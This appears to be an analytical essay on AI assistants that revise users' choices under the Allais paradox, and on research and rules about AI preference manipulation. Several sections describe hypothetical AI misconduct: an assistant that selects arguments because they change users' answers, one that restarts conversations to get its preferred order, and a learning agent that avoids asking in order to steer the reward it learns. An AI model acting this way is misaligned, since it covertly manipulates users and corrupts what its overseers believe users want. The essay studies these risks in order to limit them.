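Many behavioural economists assume that a person has consistent preferences underneath her inconsistent choices, and that an adviser can identify them by removing the effects of her errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this view treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists explain the shell in detail, but they assume the agent's rationality without giving a psychological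 explanation for it.

They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Price ranks the tariffs whatever the customer thinks of them, but no such independent standard ranks S′ and R′.

Infante and colleagues' main example is a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If the health benefits of the fruit and the pleasure of the cake don't settle which is better for him, SuperReasoner can still feel drawn to whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. So even after an adviser has removed every error from a person's reasoning, that person may still have no consistent preference.

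If Anna had the same powers, she could compare the list of probabilities with the ticket table and weigh every argument, but she might still lean towards R′ when she looked at the list and S′ when she looked at the table. In that case, neither answer was a preference she already held. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about Savage. Two of his choices conflicted, so he added a third, asking himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of the larger prize, and let his answer settle the conflict. He was free to do so, but they see no reason to think that this led to the uniquely correct answer.

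Dietrich and colleagues, who include Sugden, examine whether Savage's reasoning works at all. They start from the philosopher John Broome's observation that believing in a requirement of rationality does not give a person a way to reason herself into meeting it. In their reconstruction, Savage avoids this problem because he never reasons from an axiom:

1. Assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 wins, he would rather have S′ than R′.
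2. Assuming that another ticket wins, he would just as soon have either.
3. One of tickets 1 to 11 may win.
4. So he would rather have S′ than R′.

Dietrich and colleagues ask whether someone to whom the sure-thing principle seems right can reason with it, whether or not it is correct, and they conclude that he can. But on Broome's account reasoning can only create attitudes, not remove them, so Savage now prefers S′ to R′ while still preferring R′ to S′. One of these preferences has to fade by itself. Savage ended up with S′ because he approved of the ticket table as the way to look at gambles. Dietrich and colleagues say that nobody is entitled to assume the same of other people, so his story gives no support to experts who claim to correct errors that people would recognise as their own. Anna's assistant therefore needs to know whether she thinks the table is the right way to look at her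 choice, not just that she switched while looking at it.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences don't require an inner agent who reasons his way to them. That answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help Anna much. Both pairs, S with S′ and R with R′, are coherent, so an adviser who wants only coherence has no reason to prefer either.

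Infante and colleagues would let an adviser do something more modest: adjust a person's choices to fit a model, which they call regularisation. Similarly, a researcher who maps unemployment may have to assign one home to a person who has two. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and the researcher does not claim to have discovered where the person really lives. An assistant could likewise enter S′ for Anna because its model requires consistent choices, but it would be wrong to claim that she had wanted S′ all along.

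### A norm that does not depend on her agreement

The psychologist Jonathan Baron holds that argument, rather than the number of people persuaded, settles the norms of choice. If every pupil in a class kept the same wrong answer to a sum after the teacher had explained it, the answer would still be wrong. On this view, experiments like Humphrey and Kruse's provide evidence about people but cannot confirm or refute the sure-thing principle.

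Dietrich and colleagues take a similar view in their account of Savage, who regarded the principle as something like a rule of logic. He could not in good faith defend it if his own considered preferences went against it, so he had to answer Allais. But they think it was entirely legitimate for him to argue for principles that other people reject after equally careful reflection.

Under Baron's view, unlike Gilboa's test, whether Anna's original pair of choices was a mistake doesn't depend on which argument she hears. The pair was a mistake if the sure-thing principle is a sound norm, even if she would have defended it well. If the principle is unsound, she gave up a reasonable pair, even if she felt enlightened when she did so.

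Decision theorists have argued for more than seventy years about whether the principle is correct, but an assistant has to decide now what to record. Even a proof that Savage was right would not establish whether Anna should give up R′ or S. It also would not make her revision sound if she switched because the assistant seemed clever, since she would not have accepted the principle for any reason of her own.

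### When idealised selves disagree

On another popular view, what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection, for example with full information and no biases. This view allows people to be wrong about their own values without assuming that values exist independently of anyone. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an easy case in which a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot that feels nothing. He would stop wanting this if he knew, so his concern rests on a mistake.

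At first the view seems to fit Anna's case well. Ideal reflection would include both the table and Allais's defence, along with any other arguments worth hearing. If she would end up with S′ after considering them all, S′ is what she should want, whichever argument the assistant showed her first.

A user who hears everything might still reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she hears it. Carlsmith worries about this kind of disagreement between idealised versions of the same person. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make him one too. He now thinks of that change as something like brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would call it an insight. It is unclear whether his ideal reflection should include the novel.

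Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure and finds problems with all of them. One is to pick a standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, such as full information. That doesn't help Anna, who knew every prize and probability from the start. Another is to rely on her present attitudes by asking which procedure she trusts. But it isn't obvious why her opinions about procedures should count for more than her opinions about gambles. The last is to ask her idealised self, but this is circular, because one must already have chosen a procedure to know which self to ask.

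He concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions. She can decide how much authority to give her various hypothetical selves, but at some point she has to create herself by choosing. Anna might learn that she would have kept R′ after hearing Allais, think about what kind of chooser she wants to be, and still settle on S′. S′ would then be hers in a way it wasn't when she had seen only the table.

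This is attractive advice for Anna, but it is a poor excuse for a developer whose assistant shows her only one of the two arguments. It may be up to her what to make of them, but in that case she doesn't know she has this decision to make.

### When an honest explanation manipulates

Suppose the assistant tells Anna that her choices break the sure-thing principle, shows her the table and makes clear that it is arguing for changing one of them. It says nothing false and doesn't mention Allais. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition might use.

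A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, an assistant has this incentive if developers score it on how well a utility function explains users' revised choices. But a system may never learn to act on its incentive, and it can manipulate people without one, for instance by imitating manipulative text.

*Intent* means that the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect its objective. Carroll and colleagues say that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. One way to test for intent is to change an action's effect and see whether the system adapts. For example, a developer could simulate users who break the principle more often after seeing the ticket table. If the assistant then stopped showing the table, it had probably been using the table for its effect. Some philosophers require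 less for manipulation, and would call someone a manipulator for pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not. Anna knows that the assistant is arguing with her, and she is willing to listen, so this looks like persuasion. However, she may not know that a serious reply exists, or that the assistant picked this argument because it works on people like her. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance count. They do point out that someone can manipulate with true statements, for example by talking about real plane crashes to keep another person off a flight. The ticket table could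 similarly mislead Anna if she took it for the whole case.

On one account they discuss, an action *harms* a person if she would have been better off without it. The assistant left Anna worse off by her original preferences, because it led her to give up a gamble she liked better, but better off by her new ones, because it saved her from a bad choice. Comparing her with the person she would have become without the assistant doesn't settle the question, because she might have come across Savage's argument in a book and changed her mind anyway. Nobody can say whether the explanation harmed her without deciding which of her preferences count.

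The table applies the four features to two assistants that show Anna exactly the same words.

| Feature | Shows everyone the same explanation | Chose the explanation because it changes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | None from training | Yes |
| Intent | No | Probably, if it would switch when the argument stopped working |
| Covertness | Anna may not know of the opposing case | She may also not know why she saw this argument |
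| Harm | Depends on which preferences count | Depends on which preferences count |

The first assistant is persuading Anna, though it leaves out something she would want to know. The second comes much closer to manipulating her. A reviewer who read only the transcripts could not tell the two assistants apart.

A stricter definition would count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring system would then count as manipulative for choosing exercises to change what students believe about mathematics. Students can consent to such tutoring, and Anna could also ask to be taught decision theory. But she would be learning one side of a dispute, while students expect to learn accepted mathematics.

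### When both arguments work

A defender of guided reflection could say that Anna's case is nothing to worry about. Her choice depends on which arguments she hears, but if no argument could move her, she would not be reflecting. It would be worrying if her choice depended on things that give her no reason to change, such as flattery or a confident tone. As a rough check, Carlsmith suggests that it counts against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever its content. If Anna would have switched after reading any well-written paragraph, then the content of Savage's argument was not what changed her mind.

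This is a good reply, and it means that developers should not try to make people's choices immune to argument. But it explains only why each argument moved her, not what she should conclude when both arguments move her by their content. Carlsmith's novel also works by its content.

The natural next step is to give her both arguments. If she would settle on S′ whichever argument came first, that is a good reason to treat S′ as her considered choice. If she would return to R′ in either order, the one-sided explanation led her away from an answer she would have kept after hearing both arguments. But an assistant can't test both orders on the same person, because she can hear the arguments for the first time only once.

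She might also end up with S′ in one order and R′ in the other. She can't follow both arguments at once, because Savage's requires her to set the shared tickets aside and Allais's rules that out. She could still think each is a reasonable way to look at a gamble, as the weak version of Allais's conclusion allows. S′ can then be her own choice now without making her earlier choice of R′ a mistake. The assistant may act on S′ if she asks it to, but it has no grounds for recording R′ as an error or for using her case to learn what errors look like in other users.

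## Ways to limit the learner's influence on what it learns

Anna's assistant may have no grounds for recording R′ as an error, but it still has to record something, and it will keep talking to her about her money. Researchers have proposed several ways to weaken the link between what such a system tells people and what it then learns from them. Some change the conversation, while others change how the system uses people's answers or what its developers reward it for.

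### Changing the conversation

The simplest change is to show Anna both Savage's argument and Allais's, so that she at least knows a serious reply exists. Reading both takes her a few minutes. Her answer still depends on the assistant, which writes both arguments and can easily write one better than the other. The change may not reduce switching either, since Kruse found that people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read one. For some choices, presenting a second side would also be misleading. Someone who has picked a gamble that is worse at every prize level needs a clear explanation, and a developer who insisted on including a defence of that choice would have to make one up.

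The assistant can present the two arguments in random order. Over many users, this stops it from favouring one side through order, but Anna hears only one order, and that may determine her answer. Randomising is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and, if the system saves the order, lets the developer measure how much order matters. A separate program should choose the order, because an assistant that makes the choice itself could restart the conversation until it gets the order it prefers.

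Neutral names are only a partial solution. Even "choice assistant", the label Herweg and colleagues used instead of "rule", is appealing because it sounds like an offer of help. A developer could write "principle A" and "principle B" instead, but Anna would then not learn that one of them belongs to the standard theory of rational choice, which she might want to know.

An assistant can also let people revise choices that already obey the axiom, as Herweg and colleagues did. Otherwise it would never find people like the 31 in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment who switched from obeying the axiom to the Allais pattern. But this adds questions, and people tire and start leaving conflicts unresolved. Reopening a random tenth of the consistent choices would give the developer a rough estimate of how often people switch this way, with much less effort.

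Asking people again a few weeks later, without repeating the argument, should identify those who switched only to end an awkward conversation. But only 237 of the 596 Cornell students came back for their second session, and those who return may be the ones with the most settled views. A revision that lasts may still result from the assistant's influence. The Swedish participants whose political answers the researchers had falsified were still closer to the false answers a week later. Some financial decisions also can't wait a few weeks.

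### Keeping the records and the systems apart

A developer can store first and revised choices separately, along with the arguments, order, wording and display that came between them. This takes more storage and means keeping more of people's private conversations, but it lets the developer later estimate how much the revisions depended on the procedure. That estimate is impossible if the system has overwritten R′ with S′.

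But the assistant can't tell from two sets of choices alone which set to act on. The first choices aren't a pure record of what people want either, because the way gambles are displayed can by itself determine whether people pick an obviously worse one. After Anna has used the assistant for a year, even her first answer to a new problem may be influenced by the ticket table she has already seen.

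The developer can also separate the system that argues from the system that learns. The arguing system might draw on a fixed set of explanations by outside writers and receive no reward when the learner's predictions improve. It would have no direct incentive to make users more predictable. But it also could not adapt an explanation for someone who hasn't understood it, which is a serious loss if many people leave errors uncorrected because the explanation was poor.

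Separating the learner from the system that presents arguments to people fails if managers later keep whichever arguing system makes the learner's predictions look best. Even with the separation, the learner still needs a model of how the explanations affect people.

A developer could also judge the arguing system over a shorter period. In the earlier example of the woman with one gamble a month, arguing raised the total score under her current preferences only over five months or more, so adding up just three months' scores would remove the incentive to argue. However, Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter period can create other incentives to influence people, and it would not help if her later preferences determined the score.

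### Learning what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues change what the system tries to learn rather than changing the conversation. To explain their counterfactual method, they imagine a designer who tells an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect what the envelope contains. If the designer instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can put in its own message.

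The solution is to define the agent's goal by what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its message isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

To turn this into a learning rule, the designer picks a default policy, π. For each possible environment μ, the rule considers every history h that the default policy could produce there, and asks which reward function R the original learning process would have drawn from it:

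P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h), summed over all histories h

Here η is the new rule. The formula contains the default policy but not the policy the agent actually follows, so the method makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual agent in the small grid where an agent asks a parent about its career. Money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor are each one step away, in different directions. The father is one step from the start, the mother is two, and every move costs 0.1. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent tried to learn what she would say. The ordinary agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first.

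| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but always the same one | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only a spoken answer counted. In the second row, it avoided asking, as described earlier. In the third, it asked the father because he was nearer, and expected a reward of 5.2. It earned less than half of that because the parents disagreed half the time and the true reward matched the mother's view.

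Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct by design, and the scores depend on that choice. If the father's answer were correct, the ordinary agent would earn the full 5.2 in the third row and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The method keeps an agent from tampering with the standard its designer chose, but it doesn't help the designer choose that standard.

For Anna, the whole dispute is about which default to use. If the assistant stays silent by default, it learns S and R′, and no explanation can ever correct a mistake in its records. If it shows Savage's table by default, it learns whatever people choose after seeing that table. A fairer default might be to show both arguments, in fixed wording and random order.

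The assistant would then have to predict what Anna would have said under the default procedure whenever their real conversation went differently. It could base the prediction on users who did go through that procedure, but Anna might have answered differently. Armstrong and colleagues admit that designers would have to settle many details in advance, even what counts as asking a parent. A default without any assistant also becomes harder to estimate as fewer people remain who have never discussed their choices with one.

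### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think it is hopeless to try to stop AI systems from influencing preferences, and propose limiting how much they do so. Their "bounded influence" rule compares a person's preferences at time t, written θ(t), under the assistant's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θ(t) under π, average θ(t) under π₀)

Here d is some measure of distance. The rule permits a policy only if Δ(t) never exceeds a cap and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget.

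Suppose θ is the probability that Anna takes the safer option in problems like the second Allais problem. With the baseline assistant, which never argues, θ would be 30%. Let the cap be 0.2 and the budget 1. If her assistant's arguments raise θ to 50% in the first month, that month uses 0.2 of the budget.

If the change wears off after two months, it has used 0.4 in total. If it lasts, it uses another 0.2 every month, and nothing is left after the fifth month. From then on, the assistant could comply only by persuading Anna to reverse the change. As written, the rule therefore restricts lasting changes the most, including a correction that Anna has understood and wants to keep.

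Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but the formula measures her distance from the baseline at each moment, so she could move the full 0.2 in one conversation.

A more serious weakness is that the rule compares averages. If an assistant makes half of the users like Anna bolder and the other half more cautious by the same amount, the average does not change and the measured influence is zero. Measuring each person's distance from her own baseline would avoid this, but nobody can observe how the same person would have developed under both policies.

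The measured influence also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If a human tutor would have shown Anna only Savage's table, an assistant that does the same has no measured influence. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's preferences already reflect something harmful, such as addiction. They offer the rule as a sketch, without experiments or recommended values for the cap and the budget.

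Two of their other constraints are relevant to the Allais case. One forbids a system from increasing the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This is sensible, but it can't settle the disagreement between Savage and Allais, who agreed on the facts. Under the other, a system that is unsure what someone wants must keep that person's options open instead of committing to one guess. This is more useful for Anna, because either of her possible revisions could still be what she wants.

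### Asking people how they want to change

Some people welcome a change in their preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of one of them, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender system that never shifted anyone's tastes could not help with this. Ashton and Franklin argue that systems should learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. These include views about how their preferences change as well as what they become, since a person may be glad to change through study but resent changing through advertising.

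One proposal is that a system should predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask for her consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also tell her what it thinks she likes, so that she can correct it. A user who has watched a few musicals from the 1970s might reply that she has no lasting taste for them, and the system would treat those viewings as an anomaly.

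Before showing Anna any argument, her assistant could tell her that 16 of the 33 people who gave the same answers as she did in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment began to obey the axiom after reading Savage's case. It could then ask whether she would like to read his case, both cases or neither. This is easy to do, and it warns her that her answer may depend on what she reads. But hearing that about half of these people changed may itself make her think that she ought to, and she can't fully judge an argument before she hears it.

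People's wishes about their future preferences can also conflict with the preferences they later have. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule her current request or defeat the purpose of her original one.

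Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they note that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her other preferences with her consent. They don't know how hard this would be. It might be easy in the Allais case, because most people already like the idea of being consistent, and an assistant that encouraged the idea would soon have users asking it to find their contradictions.

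### A protocol for the Allais pattern

A developer could combine several of these remedies to decide whether the Allais pattern is a mistake that an assistant should correct. Volunteers who have chosen S and R′ would go at random into five groups, and everyone would then choose again:

- with no argument
- after Savage's argument
- after Allais's argument
- after Savage's argument and then Allais's
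- after Allais's argument and then Savage's

A few weeks later, the developer would ask them all again without any argument. If nearly everybody in every group moved to the same new pair of answers and stayed there, the assistant could treat the original pair as a mistake. If the result depended on the group, the assistant would keep separate utility models for the different revisions. It would act for a user only where the models agreed, and otherwise ask her.

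Researchers have figures for only one of these groups. In that group, 16 of 33 people switched after Savage's argument. That is already too few for the Allais pattern to count as a mistake, although 33 people and one pair of gambles are limited evidence. An assistant that followed the protocol today would therefore have to keep several models.

Suppose two models both set the utility of $500,000 at 1. A cautious model, fitted to S and S′, puts the utility of $2,500,000 at 1.05, and a bold model, fitted to R and R′, puts it at 1.3. When the choice is between a chance q of $500,000 and a chance r of $2,500,000, the bold model gives the larger prize the higher expected utility whenever q/r is below 1.3, and the cautious model does so only when q/r is below 1.05. The models rank the two options differently only when q/r is between 1.05 and 1.3.

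Both models obey expected utility, so neither describes Anna's original answers. To represent those, the assistant needs a third model with an extra value for certainty, as in the earlier example of a richer learner. Here, the third model assigns the larger prize a value of 1.3 and adds 0.3 to the value of any certain option.

| Choice | Cautious model | Bold model | Model with a value for certainty |
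|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 for certain, or a 50% chance of $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A 60% chance of $500,000, or a 59% chance of $2,500,000 | Larger prize | Larger prize | Larger prize |
| $500,000 for certain, or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Larger prize | $500,000 |
| $500,000 for certain, or a 96% chance of $2,500,000 | Larger prize | Larger prize | $500,000 |

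The assistant can decide the first two cases for Anna but should ask her about the third, where the three models disagree. It must keep her original answers to detect that disagreement. Without them, it would have only the two models that obey the axiom, which agree, and it would gamble her $500,000 even though she may be someone who would never risk a sure fortune.

This caution can leave mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a woman chose R′ because she misread the list of probabilities, and only the ticket table would make her notice. People like her would switch in the groups that saw the table and not in the others, so the protocol would treat a misreading as a matter of taste. The developer could ignore the groups that didn't see the table, but a follower of Allais could just as reasonably ignore the groups that didn't hear Allais's argument.

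The experiment would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standard, a researcher needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points between two groups. Only 22% of Humphrey and Kruse's subjects began with SR′, so filling five groups would mean testing about 8,700 people. An AI company could do this easily, but few university laboratories could.

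Even a clear result wouldn't settle Anna's own case. Suppose 90% of people switch to S′ in each of the five groups. The same kind of people might switch every time, but each procedure might instead fail with a different tenth of the population, so that only half of all people would switch under all five. Anna might have switched in her conversation even though she would have kept R′ after a different one. The assistant could therefore reasonably suggest that she may have made a mistake, but it should ask before correcting it.

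### What the current rules forbid

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright in Article 5, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
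- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An assistant that openly argues for the sure-thing principle but leaves out Allais's objection to it would almost certainly be legal. Anna might not have chosen S′ otherwise, which meets one condition for illegality. But she knows the assistant is trying to persuade her, and everything it tells her is true. A lawyer could claim that hiding the opposing case impairs her ability to decide, but would still have to show significant harm, and S′ is a reasonable gamble.

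The case would be stronger against an assistant that had learned to press the argument only on people who give way easily, if they lost their savings as a result. The EU AI Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, so being easily persuaded would not be enough by itself.

The Act's ban is much narrower than Ashton and Franklin's idea of manipulation, which includes any deliberate change to someone's preferences without their permission, even if they can see it happening. By that standard, an assistant that set out to change Anna's mind without first asking her would be manipulating her, even if it argued openly.

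The AI companies' published rules have no such threshold of harm, and they come closer to forbidding the one-sided explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, permits "well-reasoned arguments" to change people's beliefs and actions. Savage's argument qualifies, so presenting it is not manipulation by this standard. But the document also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, and calls for balanced perspectives where relevant. The one-sided explanation would lack that balance in any case, and it would probably create a false impression if Anna came away thinking that no serious reply existed.

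Much depends on how the assistant frames the explanation. According to Anthropic, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, as long as the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, it could tell Anna that expected utility theory rules out S with R′. Telling her that she has made a mistake needs more support, because that is a claim about her.

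Anthropic's rule of thumb is that it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects her to be upset on finding out. This could distinguish the two assistants described earlier, whose transcripts look the same. The one that shows everybody the table could easily tell Anna so, while the other would have to admit that it picked the table because it changes people's answers. However, Anthropic says on the constitution's web page that the document applies to the general-access Claude models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

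OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a new structure built around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

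*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to guided reflection. A model may raise considerations that a user has overlooked and help her think again, for example before she sends an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. So an assistant may point out to Anna that S and R′ conflict, but it may not enter S′ for her just because it expects her to end up agreeing with Savage.

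An earlier version of the Spec was quite strict about one-sidedness. OpenAI described its aim as "avoiding steering users with an agenda", and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that it banned steering people by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. Leaving out Allais would break that rule if his view counts as a key perspective, which it surely does after seventy years of dispute. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so a one-sided explanation probably still goes against its spirit, unless Anna has asked to hear only one side.

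The new Spec also includes guidance on what a model should infer from a user's history. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user but not overgeneralise. An assistant would be overgeneralising if it permanently classed Anna as a cautious investor because she once switched to S′ after seeing one table.
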